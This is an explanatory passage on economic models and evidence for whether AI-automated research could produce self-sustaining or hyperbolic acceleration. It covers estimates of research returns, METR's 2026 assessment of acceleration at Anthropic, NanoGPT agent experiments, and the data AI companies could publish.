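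Whether growth becomes hyperbolic in their model depends on a number they call Φ (a capital phi, unrelated to the φ in idea production functions). It is 0.95 in the first version and 2.06 in the second, and growth becomes hyperbolic above 1. The value of r cancels out of it. Jones and Tonetti choose the effect of ideas on machines so that the model reproduces the past improvement of machines. If r were twice as high, ideas would have grown twice as fast, and each idea would then have to matter half as much to give the same history. What remains is a ratio of observable quantities:

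Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)) ÷ growth of output

The automation rate, which is how fast the human share of tasks shrinks, is 1.7% a year in the first version and 4% in the second. Output grows by 3% a year and people improve by 0.5%. With the automation rate at 1.7%, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 lifts Φ to about 1.3, which is enough for hyperbolic growth. Lowering σ to 0.1 instead reduces Φ to 0.8 and long-run growth from 19% to about 4% a year.

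The value of r has very little effect on the result here, as the economy-wide figure did in the other model, though for a different reason. In Davidson and colleagues' model, chip research is so productive that general research barely adds to it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the record of automation already includes whatever effect research had. Their result depends on σ and on how quickly machines take over tasks.

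### Why the forecasts differ

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, presents the argument to a wider audience. He thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but expects large gains only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. As evidence, he notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to decide what to compute. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, adds land, natural resources and slow political and organisational change to the list of weak links.

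The history of computers also counts against the low thresholds. Jones's 2026 slides, also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show that information technology's share of US income has stayed between about 3% and 4.5% since 1985, although computing power grew enormously. If AI earned 4% of the value in every sector, the left side of Davidson and colleagues' condition would be 0.3. For it to pass 1 with the same estimates, AI would have to earn more than three times the share that all information technology earns now.

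But computers have always needed people to tell them what to do, whereas the hyperbolic scenarios concern AI that can make those decisions too. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of Jones's reasoning but disputes the timetable, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because of automation coming earlier than Jones assumes.

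The assumed pace of automation differs widely between models. In the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two versions, the human share of tasks initially shrinks by 4% a year, a rate at which it would halve in about 17 years. Davidson and colleagues' simulation begins with software research fully automated. Growth in AI labour differs as much. Machines in Jones and Tonetti's faster version improve by about 10% a year, while GATE's starting rates for chips and software imply that a dollar buys more than twice as much effective compute each year. But faster growth in AI labour does not guarantee hyperbolic growth. At a σ of 0.3, if AI labour grew 2.5-fold a year, the human share of tasks would have to shrink by almost half every year just to keep AI's share of the value constant.

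The weak-links forecasts are still changing. Jones and Tonetti label their March 2026 draft preliminary, and by Jones's talk on 1 May, the fast version's growth rate for 2040 had risen from 9.6% to 13%. Jones said in the talk that growth could explode, "but slowly", and that a change taking 30 years instead of five could still be larger than the one the internet brought. He worries that the dangers will arrive sooner than the benefits, because damage to a single weak link, such as the financial system, can harm everyone.

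## The 2026 estimate from data on AI companies

The models above take their values of r from data on chess programs, image recognition, computer chips or the whole US economy. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues calculated r from the recent growth of the companies that build the leading AI models. Cunningham works at METR, and the co-authors include Halperin, Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, whose other papers appear above. They estimated that r was 1 and concluded that AI was probably not yet improving itself strongly enough to keep accelerating on its own. The conclusion reverses if one input is changed to another value listed in the paper, and two months later new evidence cast doubt on an assumption behind the calculation.

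### Three terms multiplied together

Eth and Davidson's condition, r > 1, applies once AI does all the research. In 2026 people still do much of it, so a forecaster also has to know how much a better model adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three steps and multiply their strengths:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

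If the product is above 1, progress keeps speeding up even if the company adds no staff, chips or data. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The middle term is the percentage by which one more point on the index raises research effort. The last term is about 6.5, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2).

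Suppose that r is 1 and each point raises research effort by 5%. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which raise effort by about 25%. Because r is 1, that extra effort eventually makes the algorithms about 25% more efficient, far short of another doubling, so the loop fades. To produce another doubling, the 4.5 points would have to double research effort, so each point would have to raise it by about 15%, compounded continuously.

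### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Cunningham and colleagues get r by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. For efficiency they use *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, which found that the computing needed to train a language model of a given ability falls to about a third each year. For effort they use the growth of staff at the leading companies, which was two- to threefold a year, and of the world's stock of AI chips, which is about 3.3-fold a year. They round both to threefold, the same as the growth of efficiency, so r is 1. They leave out the work that AI agents do, because no company publishes the share of its research budget spent on running them.

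The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data on how the index rises with training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equal increase in compute would.

The threshold for the middle term is then 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

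The estimate of how much each point actually raises productivity is much rougher. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and studies from around that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published in 2026, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. Multiplying this by 1 and by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56.

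### The threshold under other estimates

Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of algorithmic progress, and each implies a different threshold. The next table keeps the 6.5 fixed.

| Inputs | r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 10 times a year | 2.1 | 7% |
| Algorithms improve 3.5 times a year | 1.1 | 13% |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year (used in the paper) | 1 | 15% |
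| Algorithms improve 2.5 times a year | 0.83 | 18% |
| Algorithms improve 1.5 times a year | 0.37 | 42% |
| Research effort grows 2 times a year instead of 3 | 1.6 | 10% |
| Economy-wide r | 0.32 | 48% |

The rates differ partly because the threefold rate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, while the 3.5-fold and tenfold rates also count improvements that developers make afterwards. With the tenfold rate, which comes from a 2026 article by Ho, the 9% estimate is above the threshold and the paper's conclusion reverses.

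That row is doubtful for two reasons. The tenfold rate describes a time when AI agents were already doing a growing part of the research, so total effort was probably growing faster than the threefold rate for staff and chips. If effort also grew tenfold a year, r would be 1 again. The tenfold rate also fits poorly with how fast models improved. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which combined with tenfold algorithmic progress would raise the index by about 25 points a year, against about 17 with threefold algorithmic progress. Anthropic's models gained only about 15 points a year before late 2025, judging by METR's figures below and assuming the company's own version of the index has the same scale.

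The threefold rate is an average for 2012 to 2023, but the staff figures begin in 2022. Nobody has data on both growth rates for the same companies in the same years.

### What a better model adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that the answers provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic framed the questions. In METR's own survey, technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, which would be a gain of 2% to 4% per point.

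Even if engineers really got four times as much done, research effort would not quadruple, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Salaries have made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain multiplies effort by only 1.6, or about 3% a point. The 9% also combines figures for two different models. The fourfold gain comes from a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller.

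Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle term, without surveys. Research on the trade-off between training and running models implies that one more point is equivalent to having 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. Multiplying this percentage by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers gives the effect on total effort. At least half of the budget would have to be spent on running them to reach the 15% threshold.

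That share is unknown but no longer negligible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, more than the daily pay of someone who earns $500,000 a year. If salaries were a third of a company's non-agent spending, and it spent as much on running agents as on salaries, agents would take a quarter of the total budget. Each point would then add 4% to 8% to research effort.

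These figures are probably rising. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and the last few may have been worth much more than the first few. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

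Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in a July note (Kwa 2026) that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled how much researchers got done. Others at METR disagreed, and his argument depends on the new code being as good and as concise as the old. A twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point.

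Each additional agent may also add less than the one before. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents' first improvements cost little, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer.

### Algorithms that need large training runs

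The 6.5 is reliable only if a better algorithm reduces the computing needed by the same factor in small training runs as in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. Ho and colleagues had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements, and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. The combined gain over the LSTM, the older network design that transformers replaced, was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

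Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's lead grew with the size of the run. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the switch to transformers reduced the computing needed 352-fold. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data gave another 3.7-fold gain, which also grows with scale. Measured in logarithms, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain they could reconstruct, which is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

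The extrapolation is long because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the exact multiples depend heavily on how they measured the LSTM's rate of improvement with scale. Ho and his co-authors had also looked for changes in how efficiency varies with scale, and their statistical fits suggested the effect was negligible.

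If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on what one compares new models with. They give the example of a series of increasingly large transformers that all use mixture of experts, an improvement in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. These models become 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but they stay exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the measured rate of progress is zero.

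The finding matters most for a company whose computing power has stopped growing. Some of the threefold yearly gain came from larger training runs that made better use of existing algorithms, and that part would stop when the runs stopped growing. The rates of 1.5 and 2.5 in the table above come from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' work, which gave 1.5 for small runs and 2.5 for the largest. With the newer figure of 2.1, r is about 0.68 and the threshold is 23%.

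Cunningham and colleagues give a reason why this might be too pessimistic. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that work well in runs of a fixed size. The runs would also already be large when they stopped growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, explains that if progress depends on scale, new algorithms could bring much greater gains at a large fixed budget than at a small one.

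### Evidence that growth is no longer steady

Dividing two growth rates gives r only if algorithmic progress is steady. Cunningham and colleagues thought this assumption was reasonable for the past, but did not expect it to hold if AI began to speed up its own development. Later in the autumn, the leading companies gave conflicting signs of whether AI had begun to do so.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval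 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The published scores can also be interpreted differently. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the discussion site LessWrong, fits them with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before.

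Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), AI wrote most of its production code, but the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

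OpenAI's November figures show AI labour growing much faster than threefold a year, but unevenly across tasks. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI said in an earlier post, *Research acceleration* (2026), that its agents had worked fewer hours than its researchers until June but 3.1 times as many by mid-August. It expected overall progress to speed up less than these measures.

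### What the acceleration implies for the estimate

If Anthropic's training compute is still growing at its old rate, better algorithms must account for the whole increase in the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. At three times the old pace, algorithms would improve 27-fold a year instead of threefold. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments count equally in research, so doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the research labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the increase in labour needed by now is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase.

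However, a company can double its pace without a self-sustaining acceleration, because the feedback loop amplifies the effect of continued growth in staff, chips and training runs. If the product of the three terms, p, is constant and below 1, the index eventually rises 1/(1 − p) times as fast as it would without the loop. Cunningham and colleagues' p of 0.56 therefore predicts a pace 2.3 times the old one, close to what METR found. METR's estimate of 1.9 implies a p of 0.47, with a confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.64. Google DeepMind's steady index would mean a p near zero.

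These figures hold only if the faster pace has settled. If it is still rising, p is higher, and the simple division also makes r too low. Rearranging the idea production function gives

r = (growth of A)/(growth of S) + (yearly rise in the logarithm of A's growth rate)/(β × growth of S)

The last part is zero when growth is steady. Suppose that algorithmic progress at Anthropic tripled in speed over a year, to 27-fold a year. Suppose also that the staff's reports are right, and their gain rose from fourfold in the spring to twelvefold in early November, a rate of about ninefold a year. With human staff and experiments each growing threefold a year, and labour and experiments counting equally, research effort grew about ninefold a year.

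| How r is calculated | r | Effort needed per point | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple division | 1.5 | 10% | 0.4 |
| Corrected for rising growth, β = 1 | 2 | 8% | 0.5 |
| Corrected for rising growth, β = 0.5 | 2.5 | 6% | 0.6 |

The p in the last column uses an estimate of about 4% more effort per index point. This comes from a threefold yearly increase in effort due to AI and dprkay's estimate that the index has recently risen by 29 points a year. The late-2026 figures raise r well above 1 and lower the threshold, but on these assumptions the loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

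The correction depends on β, and the Stockfish estimate of β is 0.48. If β is as low as 0.2, r rises to 4 and p to about 1, so the same evidence would put Anthropic at the threshold.

The pace over the next year would help show whether p is above or below 1, because it should keep rising if p is above 1 and level off if p is below 1. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. But the scores may not show any acceleration clearly, because Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks that METR used.

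## Where better estimates could come from

Nearly all the evidence on r, the returns to research, comes from research that people did, but the models apply it to research done by AI, often with thousands of times as much effort. A source supports such a forecast better if it measures the technology in the model, separates λ from β, and covers AI doing research at very large scale.

| Source | Measures the right technology? | Separates λ from β? | Covers AI research at very large scale? |
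|---|---|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BCE | Very loosely | No | No |
| US research and TFP | Only for general technology | No | No |
| Single industries, such as chips | Yes, for that industry | No | No |
| Software records, such as Stockfish | Partly | In one case | No |
| AI companies' accounts | Yes | Not so far | Only the beginning |
| Experiments with AI agents | If the task resembles real AI research | Yes, with the right design | Up to the number of agents that someone pays for |

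### How the existing sources measure up

TFP depends on modelling choices as well as on technology. Erdil and colleagues point out that economists disagree about how much growth to credit to schooling or to better use of existing workers and machines. Crediting more to these leaves less for ideas, which lowers r. They also propose that any measure of research effort should at least explain progress better than assuming that effort has no effect, but often no available measure meets this standard.

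Industry records fit the chip and software parts of a model better, but research effort and technology usually grow together in them, which makes the returns to research hard to estimate. Stockfish is the exception, but it is a chess engine, so estimates based on it may not apply to other software.

For language models the answer depends on who counts as a researcher. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025), tries two measures of effort. With the number of published papers, the central estimate of r is above 1. The other measure combines staff and computing at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year and spending on computing at 1.3 (compounded continuously), and Ho and Whitfill give computing two-thirds of the weight. Software efficiency grew at 1.1, so

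r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This r applies when staff and computing grow together. If AI multiplied only the labour, which is a third of the research input, r would fall to about 0.32, which matches the economy-wide figure only by coincidence.

Both measures miss research done elsewhere. For example, the residual connections used in language models came largely from computer vision research. University research probably grows more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r. But nobody knows how much computing power universities used each year, or how many of their ideas work in the largest models.

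### What a steady trend leaves out

Better records of the same kind would not separate λ from β, because steady growth reveals only their ratio. A period when progress changed speed could, since the idea production function also implies

yearly change in the logarithm of A's growth rate = λ × growth of S − β × growth of A

Suppose that a country's research effort grows by 4% a year and its technology by 2%, which makes r 0.5. Effort growth then jumps to 12%, and a year later technology is growing by 2.08%. The growth rate of technology has risen by 4%, so 0.04 = 0.12λ − 0.02β. Since r is λ/β, β is twice λ, which makes λ 0.5 and β 1. Cunningham and colleagues list measuring returns away from steady growth among their next steps. The surge in AI research during 2026 could make such measurements possible if companies published frequent figures for both effort and progress.

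A steady trend also gives no evidence about amounts of research effort that nobody has tried, which is why both of MacAskill and Moorhouse's equations fit the same historical record. That record would look the same if the benefit of extra researchers stopped growing at a thousand times today's number.

### How much research can go on at once

Unlike a second factory, which doubles a firm's output, a second research team adds nothing new if it repeats the first team's work. Trammell (2026) therefore puts a limit on how much research effort can be useful at any moment. He calls the tools and methods that raise this limit "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents.

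He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, test them, and repeat the process several times. A good enough simulator would let them run the tests at the same time, but someone would have to build it first.

AI research has the same problem. Some steps of a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and more chips allow more runs but don't shorten any single run. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work. AI systems may be much better at this than people because they can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time rise in the limit when AI takes over the research. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins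 might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

What this means for a forecast depends on how quickly the limit rises.

| How fast the limit rises | Result of automating research | A forecast based on a historical r above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Hyperbolic growth, as in the usual models | Holds |
| More slowly than effort, but faster than the technological frontier | Hyperbolic growth, but slower | Right about acceleration, but too early |
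| Only fast enough to sustain steady growth | Faster growth that doesn't keep accelerating | Wrong about acceleration |

A simple version of the argument shows where the boundaries lie. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and has already reached the limit, and that each 1% improvement in software raises the limit by k%. For k below 1, the idea production function becomes

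growth rate of A = θ · A^(kλ − β)

Progress accelerates if k × r is above 1. Suppose r is 2, λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes two months. If k is 1, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that infinitely many fit into about seven months. If k is 0.75, they fit into about 13 months, and if k is 0.5, every doubling takes two months. With Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2 for r, progress accelerates only if k is above 0.83.

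A historical r below 1 still rules out acceleration on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer proves that it will happen. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably cause a technological explosion. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held progress back more than the limit has, which is why past data provide so little information about k.

### Experiments on research teams

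Experiments could deliberately vary research effort and measure the effect. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen researchers larger or smaller computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. This would show how far a shortage of chips would hold back a large AI workforce. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* reached two opposite answers to that question from the same company data.

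They also want to know how much software progress comes from better training data, because progress from that source would lower their estimate of the chance of a software-only takeoff. They propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A full test would need a training run as large as the biggest in the industry, which few organisations can afford. One reader replied that existing machine-learning research probably covers most of this, and would rather study what stops AI from doing particular research tasks, such as its need for so much training data.

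Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies randomly vary how many researchers and how much computing power each team gets. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI agents instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled.

Suppose managers answered that doubling labour alone, computing alone, and both together would produce 1.2, 1.2 and 1.6 times as much progress. Doubling everything multiplies progress by 2^λ, so λ would be about 0.7. The two separate gains multiply to 1.44, which is less than 1.6, so labour and computing would be poor substitutes, with a σ of about 0.4. The survey would give no value for β, because every question starts from today's technology. Managers would also be guessing, and a doubling is far smaller than the increase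 that takeoff models assume.

Trammell proposes setting larger and larger groups of AI agents to work on the same problem for a fixed time. Suppose 10 agents make a program 5% more efficient in a week, and 40 agents starting from the same code achieve 10%. Four times the effort has doubled the progress, so λ is 0.5. If 10 agents then start from a version that is twice as efficient and gain 3.5%, β is also about 0.5, and r is about 1. Repeating the test with thousands of agents would show where adding more stops helping, and repeating it with better coordination software would show how fast that point can move.

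In the longer paper behind his article, Trammell also suggests looking at past improvements to a single program. Separate teams could have found these improvements at the same time if each works without the others, but researchers probably had to find them in sequence if each depends on earlier ones.

### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026) ran a related test with single agents in the NanoGPT study mentioned above. It defines an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would make equal progress on a problem. The agent does better than people on smaller budgets and worse on larger ones.

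In the NanoGPT contest, programmers train a model to a set standard on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most successful programmers, who recalled spending 142 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8% of the training time. An AI model also used the code to estimate how many hours each record took. METR settled on an estimate of about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

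METR then gave AI agents the 78th record, which trained the model in about 86 seconds. It ran six models for up to five days each, with 32 chips and a budget of up to $10,000, and retested their results. On retesting, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 improved the record most, by about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1%. The contest's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping.

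The horizon depends heavily on what a human improvement costs.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

According to METR, the agents' results level off because agents can find only certain kinds of improvement and run out of them. If so, agents do not simply add to the number of human researchers, as they do in most takeoff models, and an r measured on people may not apply to them.

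The study also implies a β near zero over one doubling of speed, because people needed about the same number of hours for a 1% gain whether training took three minutes or 1.5. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Even if β were 0.48, as estimated for Stockfish, the hours needed would have risen by only 40%, and the estimates of hours are too rough to reveal such a rise.

Even a perfect estimate would cover only a narrow range of effort, because a $10,000 run is small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work in the whole contest. Between 70% and 90% of most runs' cost went on experiments, which METR thinks the agents ran inefficiently. NanoGPT is far smaller than commercial models, although at least one technique from the contest has spread widely. METR did not test people working with agents. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that newer models such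 as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 are missing, so the horizons are probably out of date.

If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the horizon will no longer exist. Researchers could then measure the returns to agents' effort directly, which would give the r for AI research that forecasters need.

### Skill at choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste, the skill at the centre of the AI Futures Project's model. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research tasks. The participants chose the experiments and interpreted the results, and the same coding agent ran every experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its computing power as the best expert attempt on each task.

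The models' efficiency at tasks testing research taste doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about 15% per point. The AI Futures Project's model had used roughly eight points per doubling. When Jaffe and Sherburn substituted the faster rate, the share of simulations in which taste alone keeps progress accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. They assume that the recent rate will continue, and the tasks cover only some parts of research taste.

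The result also affects Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, in which better AI helps only by making spending on AI researchers more productive. Better taste makes experiments more productive too. If AI did all of a company's research, with two-thirds of the budget going to experiments and a third to running the AI, an extra index point would add about 10% to research effort through the experiments and 5% to 10% through the AI researchers. The total of 15% to 20% is at or above the 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. The increase would be smaller at companies that still pay many people to direct research.

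### What companies could publish

AI companies already hold much of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues list figures they think companies could safely share. The next table gives the main figures and the most likely reasons companies keep them private.

| Figure | What it would settle | Why a company might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train each model since 2024 | How fast algorithms improve, where estimates range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year | Rivals could work out how efficient its methods are |
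| Efficiency of its algorithms in training runs of several sizes | Whether progress would continue if runs stopped growing | It would show which methods work at full scale |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | How fast human effort grows, which outsiders infer from total staff | It would help rivals recruit |
| Spending on experiments, by field and year | How much a shortage of chips would slow AI researchers | It would reveal research priorities |
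| Spending on AI agents that do research | How much of the research effort comes from AI | It could draw attention from regulators |
| Total research spending, with an index of the prices paid | A separate check on the growth of effort | It would reveal what the company pays for chips |
| Trials that give some staff better models at random | How much each gain in ability adds to research | Staff without the better model would work more slowly |
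| Agents' results on real training problems, compared with people's | Whether AI effort can replace human effort | The problems themselves are secret |

A standard result in economics is that if a company divides its budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which research effort rises when it buys 1% more of that input. Even if the company is inefficient, its budget shows how much its managers believe each input contributes.

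Growth rates are much less useful without levels. OpenAI said that the share of research computing used by coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, which could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. In the first case AI agents would still be a negligible part of research, and in the second they would be close to the share that Cunningham and colleagues' threshold requires.

Chips get cheaper quickly while salaries don't, so no existing price index can convert a company's total spending into an amount of research effort. The company would have to build its own index from the prices it pays.

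Companies worry about speeding up other developers' research as well as about revealing commercial secrets. Anthropic said that the evidence it redacted from METR's assessment could help other developers in this way. That objection applies most strongly to the figures on algorithms and to agents' results on real problems. A survey of managers or a single yearly figure for the share of research spending that goes to AI agents would reveal much less.
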